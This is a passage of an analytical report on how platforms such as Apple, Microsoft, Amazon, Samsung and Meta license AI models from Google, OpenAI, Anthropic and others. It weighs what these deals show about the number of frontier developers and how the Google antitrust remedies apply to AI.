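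| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 1.2 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 1.0 | 70.2 | 67.9 |

Ergo is level with the best closed models on DeepSWE, but on Amazon's longest tasks it passes about a fifth of the time, while Fable 5.2 passes nearly three quarters. Ergo also beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on both of Amazon's private tests and loses to it on both public ones. Either Kimi's developer tunes more to public benchmarks, or Amazon's tests suit Amazon's own model. The second explanation deserves some weight because the group that built Ergo also runs the private tests.

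Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone". He sees this as typical of Amazon, which often makes its own version of services it also resells. Ergo gives customers who are wary of Chinese models an American one to download (Herrera 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). Amazon presents Ergo as a model for software engineering and business agents, so its release does not by itself change what runs Alexa+.

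Amazon also does not plan to drop its suppliers. In October Ruba Borno, who manages its cloud division's sales partners, said the division would keep working closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no single model suits every customer. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* that Bedrock offers over a hundred models.

### Samsung: several assistants on one phone

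Samsung and Google announced in January 2024 that the Galaxy S24 phones would use Gemini models. Since then Samsung has kept Google's models and added other assistants. In February 2026 it said it would add an assistant from Perplexity, an AI search company, to its next flagship phones, alongside Gemini and Samsung's own assistant, Bixby. Users can open Perplexity by saying "Hey Plex" or holding the side button, and it works inside some of Samsung's own apps (Samsung's *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026)).

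The assistants on Samsung phones do not have equal standing. Minseok Kang, who heads smartphone planning at Samsung, said the company wants to let people use the AI they prefer, but in the same conversation he said Google is its main partner. He said one more partner might join, according to TechRadar's Swedish report *Det finns möjlighet att en till partner ansluter till ekosystemet*. Perplexity also launched more narrowly, at first only on S26 phones in the United States and South Korea.

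Even on Samsung's own phones, its suppliers decide what their apps will accept. In November 2026, a trial version of Samsung's software let users build automatic routines that put a question to Gemini or Perplexity. The phone sends the question to Perplexity and reads the answer aloud, but with Gemini it only fills in the question and the user has to tap to send it, because Google's app blocks Samsung's request to send it automatically. Siddiqui (2026) tested the feature and reported this in *Samsung quietly expands Modes and Routines with AI and 7 presets*. Google may change this behavior before the final release.

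Samsung introduced its own language models, called Gauss, in November 2023, but it was not among the eight developers with models within 8 points of the frontier in August 2026. *AI Agent Bixby?* (Diaz, 2026) reports a rumour that Samsung is testing a version of Bixby that can carry out tasks as Gemini does, but even if the rumour is true, it would not show whose model Bixby uses.

### Meta: its own models, in its own apps

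Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, runs on Meta's own models, Llama until April 2026 and Muse Spark since then. But Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, announced in August 2025 that the company would license technology from the image developer Midjourney.

After publishing the weights of its Llama models, Meta moved to closed models with Muse. It has since offered an open-weight version, Muse Spark Open, which scored 28 per cent on AI SWE in Amazon's tests, against 65 for Ergo. Amazon is a competitor and chose the tests, but the differences are too wide for that to explain them fully. The closed Muse models are much stronger, and one put Meta within 8 points of the frontier in August.

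Although Meta builds its own models, other companies can still limit what its assistant has access to. Amazon has blocked both Meta's Muse shopping agent and ChatGPT from collecting information from its store. More than 400 million customers used Amazon's own shopping assistant in the year to October 2026. Amazon's Andy Jassy expects to work with outside agents eventually but thinks Amazon's will remain the main one, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026).

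### Apple in China

Apple needs a different supplier in China, where companies have to register public generative AI services with the government and Google does not offer Gemini. In February 2025 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and had chosen Alibaba's AI for its phones there. Alibaba is one of the Chinese developers closest to the frontier. Epoch AI lists licensing fees among the five ways China's leading AI companies earn money, so deals of this kind are not new to the country's developers.

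The agreement has had little visible effect. In September 2026, 19 months after Tsai spoke, most of the new Siri AI features were unavailable in China and the European Union. Farooqui (2026), in *Apple's Siri AI troubles prove Samsung's messy multi-AI strategy was right*, takes this as evidence for offering several assistants. The argument fits the European case fairly well, because Apple's dispute with the European Commission is about access for competing assistants. It fits the Chinese case less well, because Apple already has a second supplier there but lacks a product that works with it.

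### The platforms side by side

The table covers the language models behind each platform's assistant and, for Amazon, its other customer-facing applications. "Own frontier model" means a model of the platform's own that was within 8 points of the leader on Epoch's index as of 31 August 2026.

| Platform | Outside suppliers | Own frontier model | Exclusive | Start | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
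| Microsoft (Copilot) | OpenAI, Anthropic | No | No | 2023, with OpenAI | July 2026: own models take over some tasks in Excel and Outlook |
| Amazon (Alexa+, other apps) | Anthropic, OpenAI | No; Ergo came later | No | February 2025, with Anthropic | February 2026: agreement with OpenAI |
| Samsung (Galaxy phones) | Google, Perplexity | No | No | January 2024, with Google | February 2026: Perplexity added |
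| Meta (Meta AI) | None | Yes | Does not apply | 2023, with Llama | April 2026: Muse replaces Llama |
| Apple (Siri) | Google, OpenAI | No | Reportedly not | 2024, with OpenAI | September 2026: Siri AI released on Google-based models |
| Apple (iPhones in China) | Alibaba | No | Undisclosed | February 2025 | None announced |

The five suppliers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Alibaba. OpenAI supplies three of the platforms, Google and Anthropic two each, and the others one each, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for seven of the nine supplier-platform pairings. Fewer than five developers may be behind the assistants, because Perplexity runs much of its service on other companies' models.

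Four of the five companies use more than one outside supplier, for different reasons, and Meta uses none. Microsoft's router picks a model for each task, Samsung lets the user choose, and Apple has one supplier for the models inside Siri and another for questions that Siri passes to ChatGPT.

No platform switched entirely from licensing models to building them, or the reverse, between 2023 and 2026, but two shifted clearly towards one or the other. Microsoft went from using only OpenAI's models towards using its own, although these still do a small part of the work. Apple went from models it trained by itself to models based on Google's. Amazon is difficult to place because it did both. Within two years, it brought Anthropic's models into an assistant that had run on its own technology, signed a deal with OpenAI, retired most of its Nova models and then released Ergo. Samsung and Meta ended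 the period roughly where they started.

### What the undisclosed terms hide

None of these deals has fully public terms. Amazon does not publish how Alexa+ divides its work between Nova and Claude. Its statement is consistent with Nova answering all but the hard requests, which would make Alexa+ mainly Amazon's product, or with Claude answering most of them, which would make it mainly Anthropic's. A count of AI use by developer could therefore credit the wrong company with tens of millions of users.

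Outsiders don't know the size of Microsoft's discount from OpenAI or how much it pays Anthropic, so they cannot tell how much a move to Microsoft's own MAI models reflects better models and how much it reflects lower costs. Microsoft could shift a lot of work to MAI in the month the discount ends, even if its own models had not improved.

Fitzgerald's testimony made public that Google pays Samsung, but not the total. Samsung may therefore give Gemini the most prominent place on a phone because it thinks Gemini is the best assistant, or because Google pays the most. Samsung has not said whether Perplexity also pays for its place.

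OpenAI and Amazon have not said what conditions must be met before Amazon invests the remaining $35 billion. If any of them concerns how much Amazon uses OpenAI's models, Amazon's future choice of supplier would partly reflect its interest as an investor. Even less is public about Apple's arrangement with Alibaba, including whether Alibaba's model would answer users directly or only help adapt Apple's own. Apple and Google have not published the terms of their deal.

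Stock market rules have made some of this public. Anthropic's filings for its listing gave the size of Amazon's and Google's stakes. They also showed that cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon resell its models, supplied 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. That revenue includes sales to ordinary businesses, so the figure cannot be used to work out what Amazon itself pays to put Claude in Alexa+.

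## What do licensing deals show about the number of capable developers?

Some observers think Apple bought a model from Google because almost nobody can build a good one, while others think it did so because good models are now ordinary supplies, like screens or memory chips. Kshirsagar (2026), in *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus*, asks which explanation is right and points out that both could be, since a few large companies could control a product that is much the same whoever makes it.

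### The case that almost no one can compete

The argument that the deal shows concentration has five steps:

1. Apple is very rich and has its own chips and AI researchers.
2. It tried to build a competitive model.
3. It could not do so in time.
4. It bought one from a leading developer instead.
5. If Apple can't build a frontier model, hardly anyone can.

Maruccia takes the first four steps in *Apple couldn't build the best AI for Siri, so it's borrowing Google's*. Kshirsagar raises the last by asking what chance start-ups have if Apple cannot mount an independent effort.

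Apple has the money. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that its operations generated $117 billion in cash in the nine months to June 2026, and that it spent $62 billion buying back its own shares. At that rate, a year of buybacks would pay for two years of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at the third-quarter 2026 level. Apple was less well placed in chips and staff. It designs its chips mainly for its own devices and pre-trained its newest models on Google's chips. When it chose Google, it was also losing AI researchers, including the head of its models team, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*.

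Apple probably did not try to develop AI at the leaders' scale. Company accounts compiled by edgar.tools show that it paid $11.1 billion for property and equipment in its 2021 financial year, and $10.7 billion, $11.0 billion, $9.4 billion and $12.7 billion in the next four. In 2026 it paid $9 billion. These figures do not reflect the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

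Capital spending leaves out rented computing power, which Apple would record as an operating expense. Apple's research and development spending rose by about $11 billion in its 2026 financial year. In its filing for the first nine months, Apple attributes the rise mainly to infrastructure, including AI, and to staff. If all $11 billion had gone to AI computing, it would equal about a quarter of Anthropic's yearly computing bill, though part of that bill pays for serving customers. Most of the increase came after Apple had chosen Google.

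Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, seems to share the doubt. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that he was frustrated by what he saw as Apple's reluctance to embrace AI as urgently as its competitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Apple Bringing Agent Capabilities To Siri*.

Apple had less to gain from building a frontier model than most companies. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* argues that AI does not immediately threaten Apple's core business, because people use ChatGPT and Claude as apps on their iPhones. A company whose main business is selling models has a much stronger reason to pay for one. So even if the cost kept Apple from seriously trying, despite all its cash, it would not necessarily put off others.

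Apple was also short of time. It had advertised the new AI features with the iPhone 16, and some customers sued when the features were missing, according to *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026). Other companies, such as xAI and Meta, have reached or returned to the frontier within a year or two. Apple might have done the same by 2027 or 2028, but it had promised a better Siri much sooner.

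The weakest step in the argument is generalising from Apple to other companies. Moonshot's annualised revenue is about $1 billion, which Apple takes in less than a day, yet in August 2026 Moonshot's best model scored just above Google's on Epoch's index. A shortage of money did not keep Apple from the frontier, and whatever did need not hold back a poorer company.

In spring 2026, an unsigned commentary by crossentropyhq counted three exits from the frontier in six weeks, leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Apple had licensed Gemini, xAI had lost nine of its eleven co-founders, and Meta had delayed a model and was reportedly discussing its own Gemini licence. But by the end of August, Meta and xAI were both among the eight developers within 8 points of the leader. Apple had never been at the frontier, so its deal could not have reduced the number of frontier developers.

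### Making or buying

Companies often buy things they could make themselves. Kshirsagar notes that Apple has bought screens from Samsung and chips from Intel. Kahn and Nolan add that Apple has a history of learning from its partners in key technologies such as chips, then bringing the work in-house. Apple never did this in web search, and relying on Google's search engine has not hurt its growth. When a deal is signed, it can be hard to tell whether it will lead to an in-house product or last for decades.

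A company that is able to build its own model may still be better off licensing one. Licensing makes sense when the price of the licence plus the cost of adapting the model is lower than the cost of building an equally useful model, including whatever the company loses while it waits.

"Equally useful" may also be a modest standard. Stratechery's *Apple and Gemini, Foundation vs. Aggregation, Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026) argues that Apple needed only a "good enough" model because its phones were selling well without one.

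Suppose it would cost a platform $10 billion a year to build a suitable model, and it would cost a supplier $0.5 billion a year to provide one. If only one supplier has a suitable model, it can charge almost $10 billion. If two have equally good models and both want the contract, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $0.5 billion. The platform buys in both cases, so the purchase itself shows only that buying was cheaper than building. Any evidence about the number of capable suppliers has to come from the price.

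A company can license a model and still develop its own. In January, Stratechery took the agreement to mean that Apple was giving up pre-training, but in June Apple said it had scaled up pre-training. Microsoft and Amazon also use other companies' models while training their own.

### The case that models are interchangeable

The opposite argument rests on the price Apple paid. Gruber compares Apple's choice between Google and Anthropic to choosing between a Mercedes and a BMW, where a buyer who slightly prefers one will still take a much better offer on the other. 9to5Mac reports that price, rather than performance, was the deciding factor. Kshirsagar reasons that Apple would have paid more if good models were scarce and clearly different from one another. Dubach, in *Apple's AI Bet*, sees the same similarity between models in the wider market, where Claude and Gemini became comparable to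 GPT-4 within months of its launch.

The reports suggest that Apple had several models to choose from. It tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. But fewer companies would sell on terms that Apple would accept. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple's main models so that it could concentrate on its own devices.

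Anthropic reportedly wanted far more money than Google. According to MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026), Mark Gurman of Bloomberg said in a podcast that Apple had planned to rebuild Siri around Claude until Anthropic asked for "several billion dollars a year", with the price doubling annually for three years. If "several" means three, Apple would have paid $21 billion over three years ($3 billion, then $6 billion, then $12 billion), compared with Google's reported price of $3 billion.

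Sellers of interchangeable goods don't usually ask prices seven times apart when they want the same customer. Anthropic may have thought its model was worth the higher price, had no computing power to spare, or not needed Apple's business. It's unclear from Gurman's account which explanation is right, but only one supplier seems to have offered a price near $1 billion.

Apple's own use of AI is further evidence that the models differ. Gurman said that Apple "runs on Anthropic" internally. Its staff use Claude for product development, and Apple keeps custom versions of Claude on its own servers. Siri uses a model that Apple developed with Google's help, but Apple's engineers use Anthropic's. Several models may well answer everyday phone questions similarly enough that price decides between them. Programming is a harder test, and Apple seems to have been less willing to switch models for it.

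Even if the models were identical, this would not show that many companies can make them, because two or three rivals are enough to push a price down, as in the example above. The three companies whose models Apple reportedly tested are also the only three that have ever held the top score on Epoch's index.

Apple's list of candidates probably understates how many developers had a good enough model. In August 2025, xAI and Alibaba were also within 8 points of the frontier, but neither appears among the reported candidates for Siri outside China. Buyers care about things other than capability. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Kahn and Nolan that Google may have been able to offer stronger privacy and intellectual property guarantees because it owns its cloud.

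### How low is $1 billion a year?

Apple's accounts do not confirm the fee Bloomberg reported in *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025). The June filing lists $27.6 billion in long-term purchase commitments, a category that includes licensed intellectual property, but does not list Google's share separately.

The table compares the reported fee with some larger sums.

| Yearly sum | Amount | $1 billion as a share |
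|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's expected capital spending, 2026 | $195–205 billion | 0.5% |
| Apple's share buybacks, at the rate of the nine months to June 2026 | about $83 billion | 1.2% |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | about $40 billion | 2.5% |
| Google's payments to Apple for search | over $20 billion | under 5% |
| Apple's property and equipment, year to September 2026 | $9 billion | 11% |

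Anthropic's bill is the closest of these to the cost of staying at the frontier. If half to three quarters of it goes on serving customers, Anthropic spends about $10 billion to $20 billion a year on developing models. Building a frontier model would therefore cost Apple roughly 10 to 20 times as much as its licence fee, before salaries.

Developing a model that trails the frontier costs less than developing one at the frontier, but probably more than the licence. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised an average of nearly $7 billion each in the first eight months of 2026, though they will not spend all of it in one year.

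The low fee is weak evidence that models are interchangeable. A developer pays for training only once and can license the model to many customers, so one customer's fee can be far below the cost of development whether the field has three developers or thirty. For example, twenty customers paying $1 billion each would cover a $20 billion development budget.

Google may also have accepted less money because it values access to Apple's customers. Kahn and Nolan estimate that there are about 1.5 billion iPhone users. They suggest that Google might eventually earn a share of purchases made through Siri, or get its Gemini app preinstalled on iPhones. Stratechery quotes a report that Google's leaders hope the deal will lead to Gemini being offered on Apple devices the way ChatGPT is. If such benefits were worth $3 billion a year to Google, it could sell a model worth $4 billion for $1 billion and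 lose nothing.

Google appears to have received little of this so far, since Siri AI does not rely on Google Search and does not yet let users choose Gemini. But Google set its price in 2025, when it could still hope for more.

Apple and Google's other dealings make the fee even harder to interpret. Gruber quotes Bloomberg as saying that Google made more financial sense partly because of the companies' search relationship. Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for search, so a 5 per cent change in that payment could offset the whole AI fee. Outsiders cannot tell what Apple effectively pays for the model without seeing both contracts.

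A low price could even be a sign of concentration. According to Stratechery, Google charges so little "probably to ensure that Apple never truly tries" to build its own model, and the search payments follow the same strategy. Gruber suggests that Google may have wanted to keep OpenAI and Anthropic out. On these accounts, a strong developer is giving up money to prevent competition. Nobody has produced direct evidence of Google's motive, but the price fits this explanation about as well as it fits the view that models are interchangeable.

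### How much should one deal change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little a single deal can establish. Suppose someone thinks that the field is equally likely to be concentrating or spreading, then learns that a large platform has signed a licensing deal. The formula is:

P(concentrating, given a deal) = P(deal if concentrating) × 0.5 / [P(deal if concentrating) × 0.5 + P(deal if spreading) × 0.5]

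If the probability of such a deal is 0.6 when the field is concentrating and 0.4 when it is spreading, seeing one raises the probability that the field is concentrating from 0.5 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption about platforms | P(deal if concentrating) | P(deal if spreading) | Belief in concentration after the deal |
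|---|---|---|---|
| They license somewhat more when few can build | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| They nearly always license | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| They license equally often in both cases | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| They license more when there are more sellers | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| They hardly ever license unless few can build | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The deal is strong evidence only under the assumptions in the bottom row, which are hard to believe. Platforms have licensed models both when the frontier was crowded and when it was not. Apple made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, and at the end of July that year seven developers were within 8 points of the leader. Apple signed with Google in January 2026, and two weeks earlier only three developers were that close. Microsoft was already using OpenAI's models in 2023, when GPT-4 had almost no competition. This record fits the second and third rows best.

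The fourth row is also plausible. When many developers have good models, prices should fall and a platform has less reason to build its own. When only one does, that developer may refuse to sell or may charge too much. Apple's reported talks with OpenAI and Anthropic ended in those two ways, though neither company was the only developer with a good model.

The deals are weaker evidence of concentration together than they would be if they were independent. There are nine pairings of a supplier with a platform among the five companies compared earlier, but the same three suppliers account for seven of them, and the platforms all faced the same rush to put AI into their products. Once the first few deals have shown that platforms in this position tend to buy, the rest add little. With the probabilities in the top row, each deal multiplies the odds of concentration by 1.5, so treating all nine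 as independent would raise the odds from even to about 38 to 1, or 97 per cent, which is too high.

The details of a licensing deal can matter more than its existence. Suppose that a buyer would have at least three suitable models to choose from with probability 0.7 if capability is spreading and 0.4 if it is concentrating. If news of the deal had raised a reader's probability of concentration to 0.6, learning that the buyer had tested three suitable models would lower it to about 0.46.

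### Deals that nobody hears about

Signed deals get more attention than decisions to build, because platforms usually announce that they have licensed a famous model, and reporters cover it, but they seldom announce that they considered licensing and decided against it. Suppose that 20 companies need a model, and that eight license one while the other twelve build their own or go without. If the press reports all eight deals but only three of the other decisions, licences will make up 73 per cent of the reported decisions, although only 40 per cent of the companies licensed a model.

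Meta's reported talks about Gemini, for example, made news in March 2026, and crossentropyhq cited them as evidence that Meta was leaving the frontier. Meta later ran its assistant on its own Muse Spark instead. Microsoft is gradually replacing outside models in Excel and Outlook, but this involves no signed deal, so a list of deals would still show it only as a customer of OpenAI and Anthropic.

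Failed talks are also easy to miss. In 2024, Apple and Google came close to agreeing that Gemini would answer Siri's general-knowledge questions, but 9to5Mac reports that they never reached a deal. The public knows about this because reporters follow Apple closely. Few people would notice if a smaller phone maker and a smaller developer failed to agree on terms.

Secrecy can also hide signed deals, which pushes the error the other way. In November 2025, Bloomberg expected Apple and Google not to promote their agreement publicly. Gruber thought silence would suit both, since Apple could change suppliers without explaining why and Google would not have to answer for a more restricted version of Gemini. Apple and Google eventually announced the deal, but Apple's internal use of Claude became widely known only when Gurman mentioned it on a podcast. Some platforms may run on models that no outsider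 has identified.

A list of licensing deals covers only companies that want a model for their own products. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek do not appear on it as buyers, although their progress is the main evidence that more developers have reached the second rank.

### What would make a deal more informative?

Five features of a deal say more about the number of capable developers than the signing does:

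| Feature | If few developers are capable | If many are | Apple and Google so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | One or two make offers | Many make offers | Three tested, one offer near the final price |
| Price over time | Rises for the same quality | Falls for the same quality | No known renewal |
| Exclusivity | The supplier can demand it | The platform buys freely | Reportedly not exclusive |
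| Switching | The platform stays when rivals are cheaper | It moves for a better price | None known |
| Right to build on the model | The supplier sells answers only | Suppliers compete to offer more | Apple may train on Gemini's outputs |

The useful number of bidders is the number of developers whose model met the buyer's standard and who made a serious offer. Platforms almost never publish this number. Press reports about platforms' tests name only the most famous candidates and do not show which developers were willing to sell.

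Changes in price over time are more useful evidence than the price at signing, provided that quality and use stay the same. If Apple still pays $1 billion in 2028 for a much stronger model, the price of capability has fallen. If it pays $4 billion because Siri handles four times as many requests, the price per request has not changed. Anthropic reportedly wanted to double its price every year. A supplier that could do this without losing the customer would almost certainly have few rivals.

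Whether Google's deals are exclusive is weaker evidence of how many capable developers there are than it would be for companies without its antitrust history. The judge in the search case restricted exclusive deals and barred Google from multi-year agreements with other companies, including for generative AI products, Axios reported. The deal with Apple reportedly falls outside the order, but Google may have chosen a non-exclusive deal anyway to avoid trouble with the court.

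Customers' decisions to switch suppliers may be the best test of whether models are interchangeable. Kshirsagar proposes watching whether large customers switch because of price, which would suggest that models are interchangeable, or stay with one supplier because its model performs better. The evidence is clearest when a platform moves important work between suppliers without losing quality, as Microsoft's router is meant to allow. Apple might change supplier without outsiders noticing, because Siri does not carry Google's name.

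The right to build on a model is the only feature of these deals that could add a capable developer. If an independent test later placed one of the models Apple refined with Gemini's outputs within 8 points of the leader, the licence would have helped to create a frontier developer. Kshirsagar would treat the deal as a surrender if Apple's internal team shrank and its own models fell further behind. Apple's accounts for 2026 are ambiguous, since research spending rose by a third but capital spending fell by more than a quarter.

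## Do licensing deals themselves concentrate the field?

A licensing deal can strengthen a leading developer by bringing in money for its next model, showing it what people ask an assistant, and putting its product in front of users before any rival's. It can also lead the licensee to stop training its own models. Apple's agreement with Google has probably had little of this effect so far, because the fee is small for Google, Apple says it shares no user data, and the assistant carries Apple's name. Google's payments to phone makers that preinstall its Gemini app could strengthen Google more, since they resemble the search contracts that an American court has found illegal.

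### Money for the next model

Once a developer has trained a model, it can put much of the income from each extra licensee towards the next model. But Apple's reported $1 billion a year will make little difference to Google, because it would cover about two days of Alphabet's planned capital spending.

The same fee would matter far more to a trailing developer such as Moonshot, roughly doubling its revenue. Licence income therefore concentrates the field mainly when the price is high and the supplier already leads. Anthropic's reported offer to Apple would have met both conditions. The price might have reached $12 billion in the third year, nearly a fifth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in 2026.

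Investments that come with deals can be much larger than licence fees. The first part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI equals 15 years of Apple's reported fee. OpenAI has promised to spend even more on Amazon's cloud, but in return it gets the computing power it needs to train its next model.

### What the supplier can learn from users

A company that runs an assistant can see which questions people ask, which answers they reject and how they rephrase a request. It can train its next model on all of this.

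Apple's published privacy terms close off this route for Google. Apple says its new models run only on its devices and in Private Cloud Compute, which never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. The same guarantees apply to the model that runs in Google's data centres. Apple also says it does not train its models on users' private data or interactions. It has therefore given up a potential source of training data, since Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day.

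These are Apple's own statements, and the contract with Google is secret. They also describe only Apple's models, not what OpenAI may do with questions that Siri passes to ChatGPT. The deal could still help Google in other ways, such as through the fee or by reducing Apple's need to build a rival model.

### Google's search payments to Apple

The best-documented precedent involves the same two companies. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's browser, and paid $20 billion in 2022. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled, in the American government's antitrust case, that Google had used such contracts to maintain a monopoly illegally. By then Google handled about 95 per cent of searches on smartphones.

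Mehta (2025), in the remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC*, explains how Google's contracts reinforced one another. The search boxes they covered handled about half of all searches in the United States. Those searches brought Google advertising revenue, as well as data about what people type and click that it used at every stage from crawling the web to ranking results. Better results attracted more users, while rivals had too few searches to learn from and less reason to invest. Google could also raise advertising prices with little fear of competition, and it used the profits to pay its partners more in the next round of contracts.

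Mehta attributed only part of Google's success to the contracts. He credited its engineers with building the best search engine and noted that Microsoft had missed the move to mobile phones. Google argued that it already had 80 per cent of searches before the period in question. Mehta concluded that the evidence justified limits on Google's conduct but not a forced sale of its Chrome browser.

The comparison with AI models is strongest for Apple's incentive to build its own product. In 2024 Mehta found that the prospect of losing Google's money "disincentivizes Apple from launching its own search engine", although Apple had built the capacity to do so. Google replied that there was "zero evidence" that Apple would have entered the market under a non-exclusive contract. A cheap model licence could similarly discourage Apple from developing its own models.

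In other respects the two deals are very different:

| | Search default | Gemini-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Google, $20 billion in 2022 | Apple, reportedly $1 billion a year |
| Who receives users' requests | Google | Apple's private system, which keeps nothing, according to Apple |
| Whose name users see | Google's | Apple's |
| Effect on Apple of building its own | It loses Google's payment | It saves the fee but pays for development |

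Because Apple pays Google, rather than the reverse, Google cannot use their agreement to start the cycle that Mehta described. Google gets no searches, advertising revenue or data from Siri's users.

Google's payments to Samsung for preinstalling the Gemini app are a closer match. A person who opens Gemini on such a phone is using Google's own assistant, so their questions go to Google.

### What the court allows Google to do with AI

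The remedies ruling of 2 September 2025 covers generative AI, although the case was about search. Chatbots had become an early threat to search engines between the original trial and the remedies hearing, and Mehta wanted to stop Google from doing with Gemini what it had done with search. He barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He still let Google pay for placement, because a ban would have substantially harmed companies that depend on the payments.

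The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, contains the detailed rules. For devices sold in the United States, or deals that cover the country:

- Google may not license its Play app store, or any other app, on condition that a phone maker carries its AI products.
- Google may not pay a phone maker or mobile carrier on condition that it avoids rival AI products.
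- An agreement that makes payment depend on the placement or use of a Google AI product must end within one year.
- Google may not make payment for a default in one Apple feature, such as Safari, depend on a default in another, such as Siri. Apple must also remain free to promote rival AI products.

The last rule keeps Google's search payments separate from any default for Gemini in Siri. That matters because Google's search relationship with Apple reportedly helped Google win the model deal.

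The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts that Google asked for looser rules on AI, which would let it license YouTube and Google Maps on condition that a partner carried only Google's AI products. Google argued that it had no market power in AI. Judge Mehta answered that a remedy can cover products in which a monopolist is still weak, because the remedy's purpose is to let others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors.

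Google also proposed multi-year contracts that a partner could leave each year. Mehta instead required contracts to end after one year, because partners had usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else. If rivals know when a contract expires, they can prepare a bid.

The one-year limit probably does not apply to Apple's Gemini licence, which the companies describe as a multi-year collaboration and which reportedly falls outside the order. The limit covers products that Google itself offers and whose main functions include answering questions, whereas Siri is Apple's product. But the judgment's definition of payment includes "preferential licensing terms", so a lawyer could argue that Google paid Apple by giving it a low price in return for using Gemini. No court appears to have decided the point. If Google paid to make its own assistant the default in Siri, the judgment would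 clearly apply.

#### Sharing Google's search data

The order also requires Google to sell approved competitors parts of its search index and data about users' behaviour at cost, and to license its search results to them. AI companies can qualify, and Mehta named OpenAI as one that should have no trouble renewing its approval.

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but in October Mehta was worried about continuing delays (Koenig (2026), *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November the technical committee that oversees the remedies told him that Google could share search results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", the practice of basing a model's answers on retrieved material (Koenig (2026), *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Blocking grounding would make the results much less useful to a rival assistant.

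#### The appeal

In a 22 May 2026 filing, Google asked the federal appeals court in Washington to throw out the ruling. It said Apple had chosen its search engine on merit and no evidence showed that its partners would have picked a rival without the contracts. It also wants the court to exclude AI companies from the shared data because their products did not exist during the period the case covers, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026).

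The government and the states want stricter terms. In July they asked the appeals court to consider banning payments for the search default (Perlman 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). The states later argued that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Unless a court changes it, the judgment lasts until February 2032.

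### Does a licensee stop building?

Apple's search deal with Google discourages it from building its own search engine, because it would lose some $20 billion a year by replacing Google. With AI models, the main obstacle is the cost of development, which Apple would face with or without a licence. Developing a frontier model might cost Apple $10 billion to $20 billion a year and save it only a $1 billion fee.

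Google's low price of $1 billion still largely removes a strong reason for Apple to build its own model. At Anthropic's reported price, Apple would have paid about as much by the third year as its own model might cost.

So far Apple, Microsoft and Amazon have all continued to train models after signing licences. The deals may still have had an effect, since each company might have spent more without them.

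A licensing deal would reduce the number of frontier developers only if the licensee was already near the frontier and stopped training its own models. Meta, which reportedly discussed licensing Gemini, is the closest example. If it had signed a deal and stopped training, seven developers instead of eight would have been within 8 points of the leader in August 2026.

A licence can also help a company learn to build its own models. Apple's might, since it reportedly includes the right to train on Gemini's reasoning. But distillation mostly speeds up the early stages of catching up, so this right is more likely to make Apple a competent follower than a frontier developer.

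The court's remedy for search uses a licence to push competitors towards independence. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of its US queries. The limit then falls over five years, so the competitor has to develop its own search technology. Apple's agreement has no known limit of this kind, and Apple can rely on Google for as long as both companies find it worthwhile.

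### Room for smaller developers

Platforms that carry several suppliers can give a small developer users it would not reach alone. Perplexity is on some Samsung phones and has a contract with Motorola to preinstall its app on new phones. Mehta found that the contract is not exclusive, but that the app is not on the home screen and cannot be opened with a spoken phrase. DuckDuckGo, a search company, lets people use models from several developers in one chat service.

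A deal with Perplexity does more to spread users than to spread the ability to build frontier models. Perplexity runs much of its service on other companies' models, so part of any extra income goes to their developers. A deal with a trailing company that trains its own models would do more to increase the number of capable developers. Apple has such an arrangement with Alibaba in China, but it has not yet led to a product that shows its effect.

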